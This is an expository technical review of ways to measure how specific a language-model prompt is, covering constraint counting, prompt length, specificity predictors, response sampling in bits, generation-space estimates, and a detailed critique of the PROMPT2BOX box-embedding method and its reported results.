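To compare prompts from different tasks, researchers need a measure of specificity that doesn't also reflect each task's subject or the length of its description. Bhuiya and colleagues note that no standard method exists. Because nobody can list every valid response to a real prompt, in practice researchers count things such as the constraints in a prompt, its words, or the different responses a model gives.

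### Counting constraints

Counting constraints works well when researchers add the constraints themselves. In ManyIFEval, for example, every constraint comes from a fixed list, so nobody needs to decide what counts as a constraint. With other prompts, reasonable readers can disagree about how many constraints there are.

Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Space Size*, give a series of five increasingly specific email prompts. The last asks for an email about job opportunities at a tech firm that discusses the sender's qualifications and follows an outline with four parts: greeting, purpose, qualifications and next steps. Two people might count the added constraints like this:

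| Part of the prompt | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| About job opportunities | 1 | 1 |
| At a tech firm | 1 | 1 |
| Discusses the sender's qualifications | 1 | 0 |
| Follows the outline | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 7 |

Reader A counts the outline as a single requirement. Reader B counts each of its four parts, and their order, as separate requirements, but doesn't count the earlier request to discuss qualifications because the outline already covers it. Reader A could reply that the "qualifications" part might be about what the firm requires, in which case the earlier request isn't redundant.

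Neither total includes implied constraints. The phrase "my qualifications" in the prompt suggests that the sender is applying for a job rather than advertising one. The email should probably also be polite and in English, and it isn't clear where such a list would end.

Bhuiya and colleagues had four human annotators compare the specificity of 50 pairs of prompts. On 13 pairs, two annotators called the prompts equally specific while the other two chose the same prompt as more specific. Bhuiya and colleagues attribute these splits mainly to different views on whether an added constraint makes a real difference. There was only one pair where two annotators chose one prompt and two chose the other.

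When asked to judge which of two prompts was more specific, GPT-5.1 mini agreed with the combined human judgement on only 56.3% of pairs. Some of the disagreement may come from the format, since people could answer "equally specific" but the model had to pick a prompt.

Counting constraints gives each one the same weight, even when the count itself is undisputed. "Mention a dog" and "avoid the letter e" each add one constraint to a story prompt. A writer can meet the first with a single sentence, and some stories would mention a dog anyway. The second excludes almost every ordinary English story because it rules out words such as "the", "he" and "she".

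### Counting words

Prompt length is a strong baseline for measuring specificity because adding a requirement usually adds words, and a program can count words without interpreting them. Bhuiya and colleagues use it as the standard a better measure has to beat.

Word count fails as a measure of specificity when extra words widen the choice of answers. Yu and colleagues include prompts such as "Come up with an idea for breakfast or lunch", which is longer than the same request for breakfast alone but allows more answers. Short prompts can also be very restrictive. The five-word prompt "Reply with the word yes", for example, has only one valid response.

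Kapur and colleagues, who found that padding image descriptions adds length without specificity, also compared longer and shorter descriptions within each type. Longer descriptions singled out their image better only when people had written them. Padded descriptions and those that GPT-4o mini wrote directly from the image showed no such trend. Among descriptions that combined details from several people, longer ones did slightly worse.

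Specificity also depends on how a writer uses the available length. When Kapur and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be as concise as possible, its descriptions became shorter, but the right image ranked about two places higher on average. When the instruction was a limit of 200 characters instead, the right image ranked about ten places lower than with concise descriptions of the same length. Thirty participants also compared descriptions of equal length and tended to prefer those with added details to those with padding.

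This measure has no absolute scale, because it depends on the other images in the comparison. The descriptions with added details gave the right image an average rank of 12.2 among 5,000 images, but 1.2 among 101. Kapur and colleagues found the same order of description types at every set size they tried, so the method can show which type is more specific, but not by how much in general. Applying it to prompts would require a collection of possible responses in place of the images, and the result would depend on that collection.

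### Predicting specificity from the wording

Before anyone studied the specificity of prompts, researchers had built programs that estimate how much detail a text contains. *Fast and Accurate Prediction of Sentence Specificity* (Li and Nenkova, 2015) introduced Speciteller, which classifies news sentences as general or specific. Li and Nenkova first trained it on 2,796 sentences from pairs in which the second sentence gives an example of what the first describes, treating the first as general and the second as specific. They then trained it on 34,000 more sentences that it had labelled itself.

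Speciteller predicts whether a sentence is specific, using features such as the number of words, numerals and capital letters it contains and how rare its words are. It was right on 81.6% of 885 sentences that people had labelled, compared with 54.6% for calling every sentence specific.

Speciteller's scores correlated with sentence length at 0.70 in one collection of encyclopedia text and 0.77 in another, partly because word count is one of its features. But it classified the six-word sentence "Shipments fell 0.7 percent in September" as specific and a 27-word sentence about the low profile of athletics in the United States as general.

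Each score, from 0 to 1, is the program's estimate of the probability that a sentence is specific. On the University of Pennsylvania's page for the tool, a sentence reporting widespread cheating in several states scores 0.05, and one about suspicious erasures at 40 Californian schools scores 0.90. Because the scores are probabilities, this doesn't mean the second sentence has 18 times as much detail as the first.

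Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting and Analyzing Language Specificity in Social Media Posts*, used a graded scale instead. They collected specificity ratings from 1 to 5 for more than 7,000 tweets and trained a program to predict them. Its predictions were off by 0.36 points on average and had a correlation of 0.73 with the ratings, which was better than earlier systems.

A specificity predictor trained on one kind of text may not work on another. *Predicting Specificity in Classroom Discussion* (2019) notes that one predictor, Speciteller, depends heavily on its training data, and bases its own ratings on a scheme from education research. In *Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction*, Ko, Durrett and Li (2019) developed a method for adapting a predictor to new kinds of text. On three kinds of text, its average error was 50 to 68% lower than that of a leading system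 trained on news. They also found predicted specificity more useful than length for deciding which examples to remove from a chatbot's training data.

These programs have a more basic problem when applied to prompts, because they estimate how much detail a text contains, while a prompt's specificity depends on how much that detail restricts the response. The prompt "On 3 March, Ana planted 14 tulips beside our fence. Write anything you like" is full of detail but allows any response, whereas "Answer in one word" has almost no detail and rules out nearly every response.

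*DETAIL Matters* measures specificity by the prompt's perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts the prompt's words less well. Average perplexity rose from 18.9 for vague prompts to 30.3 for moderate ones and 45.7 for detailed ones. Kim takes this as confirmation that the rewriting worked, but unusual wording also raises perplexity, even when it adds no requirement. And because perplexity is an average over the whole text, adding a constraint in predictable words can lower it.

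### Sampling responses to the general prompt

Another approach is to sample responses to the general prompt and count how many already meet the added constraint. If a model writes 1,000 stories and 120 of them (12%) mention a dog, the constraint "mention a dog" adds about 3.1 bits of specificity (−log₂ 0.12). Each bit halves the share of responses that remain.

Unlike a simple count, measuring constraints in bits gives more weight to those that rule out more responses. The 70% threshold that Canaverde and colleagues used to screen constraints for SEQUOR amounts to a minimum of about 1.7 bits per constraint.

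The estimate depends on the model. If another model mentions a dog in 400 of its 1,000 stories, the same constraint amounts to only 1.3 bits for that model, although the valid responses are the same for both. Changing the sampling settings can also change the estimate. Sampling therefore estimates the cost term in the equation for log₂ P(x′), which depends on both the model and the prompt.

It also works badly for rare events, as the table shows for samples of 1,000 stories.

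| Stories that meet the constraint | Estimated cost in bits | 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.3 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| 120 | 3.1 | 2.8 to 3.3 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 15.3 |
| 0 | no estimate | at least 8.4 |

"Avoid the letter e" would almost certainly fall in the last row. If two thirds of the words in a model's stories contain no e, and each word is independent, a 100-word story would lack the letter with probability (2/3)¹⁰⁰, equivalent to about 58 bits. Finding one such story would take about 400 quadrillion attempts on average.

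A researcher could get around this by adding the constraints in stages. They would estimate how restrictive the first constraint is from responses to the general prompt, then estimate how restrictive the second is from valid responses to a prompt that includes the first. But the model may write differently once the prompt mentions the first constraint, so unlike with the three-letter strings, the total can depend on the order in which the constraints are added.

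Grading errors also limit how many bits a constraint can appear to measure. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of the responses that break a constraint, even a constraint that no response meets will measure at most about 6.6 bits. The judge that Canaverde and colleagues chose missed 1.2% of violations in their tests, which would put the limit near 6.4 bits. Programmatic checks avoid most of this problem, but many constraints can't be checked that way.

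### Estimating how many answers a model considers

Some researchers estimate how many different answers a model might give to a prompt, rather than testing a particular constraint. Yu and colleagues call the set of outputs with distinct meanings the model's generation space. Measuring it exactly would take unlimited samples, so they looked for a practical substitute.

One study tested eight measures on 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one prompt clearly allows more answers than the other. For example, "Name a land animal" has many correct answers, while "What is the fastest land animal?" has one. A measure succeeded on a pair if it gave the higher score to the prompt with more possible answers.

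The two best measures were versions of EigenScore, originally a method for detecting made-up answers. The model gives ten responses to the same prompt. A program represents the meaning of each response as a list of numbers, then calculates how widely the ten lists spread out. A wider spread means a larger estimated generation space. Across five small models, with up to eight billion parameters, the best measure for each model ordered between 60% and 75% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

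An error can mean that the measure is poor or that the model's answers don't vary as they should. A model asked to choose from ten fruits may nearly always choose the same one, and EigenScore would then correctly measure a small generation space but order the pair incorrectly. This may help explain why one version of EigenScore ordered 75% of pairs correctly for the smallest Qwen3 model but 59% for the largest. Yu and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger models do worse when asked to generate something at random.

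In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) use a model's token probabilities instead. At each step of a response, they calculate the entropy of the next token, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly over more options. They add up these values over the whole response, then average the totals over many responses. The result, which they call canopy entropy, equals the entropy of the model's distribution over complete responses.

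Entropy can be converted into an effective number of responses. If a model produces eight responses equally often, the effective number is 8. If it produces one of them 90% of the time and splits the other 10% equally among the rest, the effective number is about 1.7, even though all eight remain possible.

This method needs access to the model's probabilities, but it can account for options that never appear in the sample. It counts two wordings of the same answer as different responses, so a prompt that invites long answers will tend to have a high effective number. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning, the further training that turns a basic language model into an assistant, generally reduced the model's uncertainty, though the amount varied between tasks. By this measure, the same prompt would usually seem more specific after fine-tuning, even though its valid responses had not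 changed.

Both methods count a model's answers whether or not they are valid. A model asked who won an obscure cycling race might give dozens of different names, only one of them right. The same model asked for any story might produce nearly the same one every time. The story prompt would therefore seem more specific if judged by variety. Yu and colleagues regard these as opposite cases of the same fault, in which the model's generation space is larger than the set of correct answers for the race and smaller for the story.

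### Separating specificity from topic

Even a perfect measure of specificity would not show that specificity makes a prompt difficult. A short question about a rare drug interaction may be harder than a story request with ten constraints because the model lacks the medical knowledge. Bhuiya and colleagues similarly note that a bad response may come from the model's weakness in the topic or from a very specific prompt. For example, Llama 2 70B scored poorly on a group of mainly multilingual prompts, which might reflect its ability in other languages rather than the number of constraints.

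Topic can even reverse the apparent effect of constraints. Suppose a test contains 100 medical questions and 100 story prompts, and most of the medical questions have fewer constraints. These invented results show what could happen:

| Prompts | Success with 1 constraint | Success with 5 constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 60% (90 prompts) | 50% (10 prompts) |
| Stories | 90% (10 prompts) | 80% (90 prompts) |
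| All prompts | 63% | 77% |

Extra constraints lower the success rate by 10 percentage points in each topic. In the combined results, the rate rises by 14 points, because most of the prompts with five constraints are story requests, on which this model succeeds more often.

The same measure of specificity can also work for one topic and fail for another. *Can Language Models Be Specific?* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) studied pairs of correct answers, such as "Toronto is located in Ontario" and "Toronto is located in Canada". Choosing the rarer word identified the more specific answer in 95% of location pairs, but in only 53% of occupation pairs, such as "singer" and "musician", which is little better than guessing.

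The cleanest design compares versions of the same prompt, as FollowBench and ManyIFEval do. When each version adds a constraint to the previous one, their order doesn't depend on a count or an estimate. People also find such comparisons easier. Huang and colleagues showed people pairs of answers in which one always lay within the other, and people picked the answer labelled as more specific 97% of the time. Bhuiya and colleagues used pairs that often had no base prompt in common, and their annotators agreed with each other far less often, though they had three options rather than two.

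This design doesn't remove every effect of topic, since a constraint can introduce a new topic or language. If "write a poem" becomes "write a poem in Welsh" and the results get worse, the model may just be bad at Welsh. Using many constraints with each base task makes it less likely that one unfamiliar topic or language will dominate the results.

Comparing versions of one prompt also gives no common scale across topics. Hossain and colleagues label their instructions from level 0 to level 4, where level 1 supplies the first instruction and level 4 adds worked examples. There is no reason to think that the steps between levels are equal, or that level 3 for filling a gap in a story is as specific as the third version of an email prompt.

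Measuring added constraints in bits makes them easier to compare, because it puts them all in the same unit, at least for a given model. It still doesn't measure how specific the base tasks are. Nobody knows how many more valid responses "write a poem" has than "write a Python program", so two prompts could each be three bits narrower than their base tasks and still allow vastly different numbers of responses.

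## Estimating specificity with box embeddings

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, which lets a program compare texts. To find a model's weaknesses, researchers often embed the prompts in a test, group similar ones and look for groups with low average scores. Bhuiya and colleagues argue that such groups hide the effect of specificity, because ordinary embeddings mainly capture topic. Their system, PROMPT2BOX, represents each prompt as a box, with smaller boxes for more specific prompts. If it works, researchers could estimate the specificity of any prompt without counting its constraints.

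### Topic and strictness in ordinary embeddings

Suppose a model scores 9 out of 10 on "write a romantic story" and 3 on "write a romantic story in exactly 12 sentences, without the letter e". An ordinary embedding places the two prompts close together because both are about romance, so a clustering program puts them in one group with an average score of 6. That average makes romance look like a weakness, although the ban on the letter e probably caused the low score.

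An ordinary embedding represents a prompt as a point. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, so it can show that two prompts are related but not which one is stricter. Instructing an embedding model to look for a different relation may not help much. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) examines models that accept such instructions and reports that similarity of meaning can dominate the results whatever the instruction.

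Some methods use more than the prompt's text. *ProbeLLM* (2026) adds signals such as the model's response and whether it was correct, because grouping failures by prompt text alone tends to sort them by topic and mix different kinds of error. *FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail them, and some of its groups combine general-knowledge questions with programming tasks. *CRAFT* (2026) separates each prompt's grading criteria and groups them by the ability they require. PROMPT2BOX needs only the prompt, so it can estimate specificity before any model has responded.

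### How a box represents a prompt

*Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures* (Vilnis, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced box embeddings to represent relations between concepts, such as the fact that every dog is an animal. A box is a rectangle extended to any number of dimensions. Boxes can be completely separate, unlike the regions used in an earlier method, which stretched to infinity and always overlapped. With that method, learning that something was a plant could never make it less likely to be a dog.

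In PROMPT2BOX, each prompt's box has a centre and a width in every dimension. The box extends from the centre minus the width to the centre plus the width, so each side is twice the "width". Multiplying the sides gives the volume. The similarity of two prompts is the volume of their overlap, and the entailment score is

p(b|a) = volume of the overlap of a and b / volume of a

Suppose the box for "write a story about a sailor" measures 2 by 3 and lies inside a box for "write a story" that measures 4 by 5. The overlap is the whole smaller box, with an area of 6:

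p(story | sailor story) = 6/6 = 1

p(sailor story | story) = 6/20 = 0.3

The sailor prompt entails the general one (a score of 1), but the general prompt does not entail the sailor prompt (a score of 0.3).

Boxes suit prompts that combine constraints, since the overlap of two boxes is either another box or empty. They are less suited to exclusions because, as Vilnis and colleagues note, the region outside a box is not a box. If robot stories fill a box in the middle of the box for stories, then "write a story that is not about robots" describes a box with a hole in it. This problem disappears if one dimension separates robot stories from all others, because both regions are then boxes. However, the encoder may not learn such a dimension.

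Volume also isn't a direct estimate of how many responses are valid. A box whose sides are 90% as long as those of the box around it fills 81% of that box in two dimensions, but only 0.003% in 100 dimensions. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes this shrinkage as a major obstacle to learning boxes in many dimensions. PROMPT2BOX uses the logarithm of the volume, which keeps the numbers manageable but doesn't relate them to the number of valid responses.

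### Training the encoder

The encoder, which turns a prompt into a box, learns through many small adjustments, each of which should improve its scores on training examples. Boxes with hard edges make this difficult, as Dasgupta, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Improving Local Identifiability in Probabilistic Box Embeddings*. If two boxes that should overlap are far apart, moving one slightly leaves the overlap at zero, so the training program has no information about which direction is better. Slightly moving a box that lies well inside another doesn't change the overlap either.

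Dasgupta and colleagues treat the position of each edge as uncertain and use the average overlap over its possible positions. PROMPT2BOX approximates this with a smooth version of the maximum:

smooth maximum = β ln(Σ exp(xᵢ/β))

The smooth maximum approaches the ordinary maximum as β approaches zero. With hard edges, the overlap of two boxes along one dimension is max(−1, 0) = 0 if they are one unit apart, and also 0 if they are half a unit apart. With β = 1, the smooth values are 0.31 and 0.47, so moving the boxes closer together increases the computed overlap.

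The training examples come from several sources:

- **Existing data:** This includes SURI, a collection of long-form writing prompts with many constraints.
- **Hierarchies written by GPT-4.1:** The researchers took English prompts of 8 to 150 words from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and removed near-duplicates. GPT-4.1 then wrote a series of increasingly general versions of each prompt. In an example they gave it, a request for a C++ program that checks whether a country borders the Mediterranean becomes a request for code that performs a task.
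- **Links between hierarchies:** A language model looks through the general versions of other prompts and picks the closest one that relaxes a given prompt without adding a requirement. For example, it should link a detailed request for a 1,500-word essay on employees' mental health to a request for an essay with sources and citations. These links make up about 1.5% of the training data.

During training, the encoder learns to score matching pairs higher than mismatched ones, so what it learns about generality depends partly on GPT-4.1's judgement. If GPT-4.1 treats "essay" as a more general version of "article", the encoder will tend to place articles inside essays, even though people disagree about which is more specific. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to keep the versions similar in length or slightly shorter, which should make it harder for the encoder to learn only that shorter prompts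 are more general.

### Finding stricter prompts and predicting scores

Bhuiya and colleagues compared box and vector encoders on two tasks. One was to retrieve stricter versions of prompts from FollowBench, which adds constraints one at a time. The other was to predict a model's score on a prompt from its scores on neighbouring prompts. The scores came from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-rated responses, and covered 17 models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

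| Encoder | Retrieval accuracy | Error in predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.738 | 1.5280 |
| Boxes, no entailment data | 0.687 | 1.5610 |
| Boxes, no links | 0.775 | 1.4777 |
| Vectors | 0.640 | 1.6059 |
| Vectors, no entailment data | 0.627 | 1.5605 |
| CSDelta | 0.012 | 1.5955 |
| Random neighbour | – | 1.8293 |

Boxes retrieve better than vectors even without entailment data (0.687 against 0.627), and they gain more from that data. This is good evidence for the method because FollowBench defines which prompts are stricter without using model scores. But its prompts usually get longer with each constraint, so a vector encoder that retrieved longer prompts on the same topic might also do well, and the comparison doesn't include one.

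Boxes have no such advantage in predicting scores. Without entailment data, the errors for boxes and vectors are almost identical, at 1.5610 and 1.5605. Adding the data reduced the error for boxes but increased it for vectors, so the gap between the main versions can't be due to the boxes alone.

The published results for individual models cast doubt on even that improvement. They average 1.549 for boxes trained with entailment data and 1.528 for boxes trained without it, and the boxes trained with it do worse on 14 of the 17 models. The labels on the two columns may be swapped. If the labels are correct, entailment data made boxes slightly worse at predicting scores.

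Predicting scores is also a weak test of whether an encoder captures entailment. CSDelta multiplies the usual similarity of two vectors by the difference in their magnitudes to distinguish a general prompt from a specific one. It retrieved the right prompt only 1.2% of the time, yet it predicted scores slightly better than the main vector encoder.

On examples held out from SURI, CSDelta recognised entailment correctly 95.0% of the time, compared with 86.8% for boxes and 72.5% for vectors. An encoder that uses hyperbolic space, a curved geometry suited to hierarchies, reached 97.8%, but its retrieval accuracy on FollowBench was only 0.659. The SURI test compares a few prompts at a time, so an encoder can learn which of two prompts is stricter and still do poorly at retrieval, which requires finding the right prompt among many.

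Capturing specificity made the embeddings somewhat worse at representing topical similarity. On a standard test of sentence similarity, the correlation with the labels was 0.835 for vectors and 0.760 for boxes. Without the links between hierarchies, the correlation for boxes fell to 0.661, although that version did best at both retrieval and score prediction.

### Specificity in the clustering trees

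Bhuiya and colleagues also arranged 500 UltraFeedback prompts for each model in a tree, with broad groups near the top and narrower ones below. For vectors they used Ward linkage, a standard clustering method. For boxes they developed a method that repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest value of

join distance = volume of the smallest box around both − volume the two boxes cover

The distance is small when the enclosing box contains little empty space. Both the embeddings and the clustering methods differ, so any difference between the trees could come from either.

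A good tree should place the more specific of two similar prompts deeper. When GPT-5.1 mini judged which prompt was more specific, box trees had an agreement score of 68% and vector trees 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The abstract describes this as an "approximately 33% stronger correlation", but the measure is an agreement score, and 68% is about 30% higher than 53%.

GPT-5.1 mini's judgements are of uncertain reliability, since they often differed from those of the human annotators. On the 50 pairs that the annotators compared, the box trees matched their combined judgement 66.2% of the time and the vector trees 37.2%. This comparison is more independent than the one with GPT-5.1 mini, but with so few pairs, the margin of error on the box result is about ±13 percentage points.

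The low result for vectors may also exaggerate the difference between vectors and boxes. A vector tree doesn't indicate whether deeper prompts should be more specific or more general, so in the test with GPT-5.1 mini, the researchers used whichever direction scored better. Reversing the direction in the human study could raise the vector result from 37.2% to as much as 62.8%, close to the result for boxes.

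### Counting weaknesses

To compare how well the trees isolate weaknesses, the researchers counted the clusters in which a model's average score was at or below a cut-off near its 25th percentile. They report that PROMPT2BOX finds 13.5% more weaknesses than vectors, though the figure in an earlier version of the abstract was 8.9%. But PROMPT2BOX found only 7.7% more weak clusters on average, and it found fewer for 5 of the 17 models.

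The 13.5% comes from adding up the number of weak clusters with at least two prompts, the number with at least three, and so on, so a cluster of 11 prompts counts ten times. The researchers use this total to give credit for finding large weaknesses, but it also depends on the shape of the tree.

Suppose five prompts all have low scores. If the program adds them to a cluster one at a time, the clusters have two, three, four and five prompts and contribute 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 to the total. If it forms two pairs, adds the fifth prompt to one of them and then merges the two clusters, the clusters have two, two, three and five prompts and contribute 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 8. The weak prompts are the same in both cases, so some of the 13.5% could come from differences in the shape of the trees.

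The change in the total with boxes also varied between models, from a 30% decrease for StarChat to a 63% increase for Llama 2 70B. The median was an 8% increase.

A low average doesn't show that a cluster describes a real weakness, either. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard. A language model describes the ability each question requires, and a program arranges the descriptions in a tree. The method flags a group only if accuracy is significantly below a threshold in the group and in every direct subgroup with enough questions. For example, it doesn't flag algebra as a whole if a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at basic operations.

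Zeng and colleagues tested EvalTree in several ways. On questions not used to build the tree, models did worse in the areas EvalTree flagged as weaknesses than in those flagged by two other methods. EvalTree was also generally better at recovering ten weaknesses they had planted in simulated results. Training a model on examples aimed at its flagged weaknesses raised its accuracy on a mathematics test 2.5 times as much as training it on general mathematics examples.

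*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) takes a similar approach using real results. It uses the questions' existing labels to identify groups of questions on which a model often fails, then tests whether clustering or prompting a language model can find those groups automatically. Bhuiya and colleagues didn't run such checks on their weak clusters. They describe their measures as proxies and consider a full human evaluation beyond the scope of their paper.

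Even consistently low scores may result from the scoring method. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, EvalTree found a group of sensitive requests on which GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

A box around several prompts also doesn't describe what they have in common. *COMPREHEND* (2026), which also builds a tree of prompts, has a language model write the most specific prompt that both members of a pair entail. For a request to build a neural network and another to expand an abstract on intrusion detection, the model wrote a request for a detailed technical document explaining how neural networks are structured. If the new prompt's entailment score with either original is below 0.4, the system tries again, up to twice. This low threshold allows some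 incomplete entailment, which can accumulate over several levels of the tree.

### How closely scores follow box volume

The main claim for PROMPT2BOX as a measure of specificity is that it has 45% less error than prompt length. The researchers assume that average scores fall as prompts become more specific. They define error as how far the scores deviate from a smooth curve, not as the difference between estimated and labelled specificity.

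They arranged each model's prompts by the logarithm of box volume and smoothed the scores to get an average at each point. They then fitted an S-shaped curve,

average score = L / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))) + b

where x is the logarithm of the volume, L is the height of the curve, k is its steepness, x₀ is its midpoint and b is its lower limit. The error is the typical distance between the smoothed averages and the curve. They repeated the process with the logarithm of prompt length.

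On UltraFeedback, the error was lower with volume than with length for all 16 models, by 45% on average, 20% for GPT-4 and 72% for WizardLM 13B. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations that the researchers scored with a reward model (a model trained to rate responses), the average reduction was 18%. The error was lower with length for three of the 16 models there, including Vicuna 7B, for which it was 29% higher with volume.

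The error can be low even without a strong relationship between volume and scores. If each of a large number of prompts received a random number instead of a volume, the smoothed average score would be about the same everywhere, and a nearly flat curve would fit it well.

The researchers also measured the share of the range in the roughly straight part of the curve, between x₀ − 1.54/k and x₀ + 1.54/k. On UltraFeedback, this share was more than twice as large with volume as with length, but a nearly flat curve can also have a long straight part. Their plotted curves level off at the ends, which suggests that volume isn't behaving like a random number. Still, neither measure captures how much scores fall as boxes get smaller, or how well volume predicts the score on a single prompt.

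The larger problem is circular reasoning. If falling scores are the evidence that volume measures specificity, volume can't be used to show that specificity makes scores fall. A measure of something else that makes prompts difficult could pass the same test. For example, if the encoder gave small boxes to prompts in languages it had rarely seen, smaller boxes could go with lower scores just because the models were also weak in those languages.

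This circularity is only in the test, since the researchers did not train the encoder on UltraFeedback. The close fit is therefore some evidence that volume is related to difficulty, but it doesn't show whether the reason is specificity, topic or language.

### What an independent test would need

Bhuiya and colleagues made one comparison without model scores, using two-dimensional maps of 150 prompts from each of WildChat, UltraFeedback and WildBench. WildBench is a selection of WildChat prompts chosen to be more challenging, and its prompts had consistently smaller boxes. A measure of specificity should produce this result, because WildBench prompts are more specific, but they are also harder, so the comparison can't show whether box size reflects specificity or difficulty. The maps also simplify each box to a square, because the boxes otherwise tended to collapse into thin strips.

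An independent test would compare box volumes with a ranking of prompts by specificity that is based on neither model scores nor a language model's judgement. The prompt pairs from Yu and colleagues nearly meet this requirement, because the way they built each pair determines which prompt allows more answers. The longer prompt allows fewer answers in some pairs and more in others, so a measure that only tracked length would get many pairs wrong.

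Their set also includes 500 pairs such as "Generate a poem about the moon" and "Generate anything that is not a poem about the moon", which would test whether the encoder can handle exclusions. But these prompts follow templates, so an encoder that handles them might not handle real prompts as well.

For real prompts, people would need to label more than 50 pairs, preferably pairs that share a base task. Researchers could then test whether volume helps predict the labels once length is known. *Granuscore* (2026) used this kind of test for its measure of how coarse or fine-grained a text's language is. Adding the measure to sentence length improved predictions of sentence specificity in every subject area the paper covered.

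The test prompts should also come from sources other than WildChat and SURI, which supplied training data for the encoder. If box volume matched the labels on such prompts, researchers could then check whether models score lower on prompts with smaller boxes than on others of the same topic and length.
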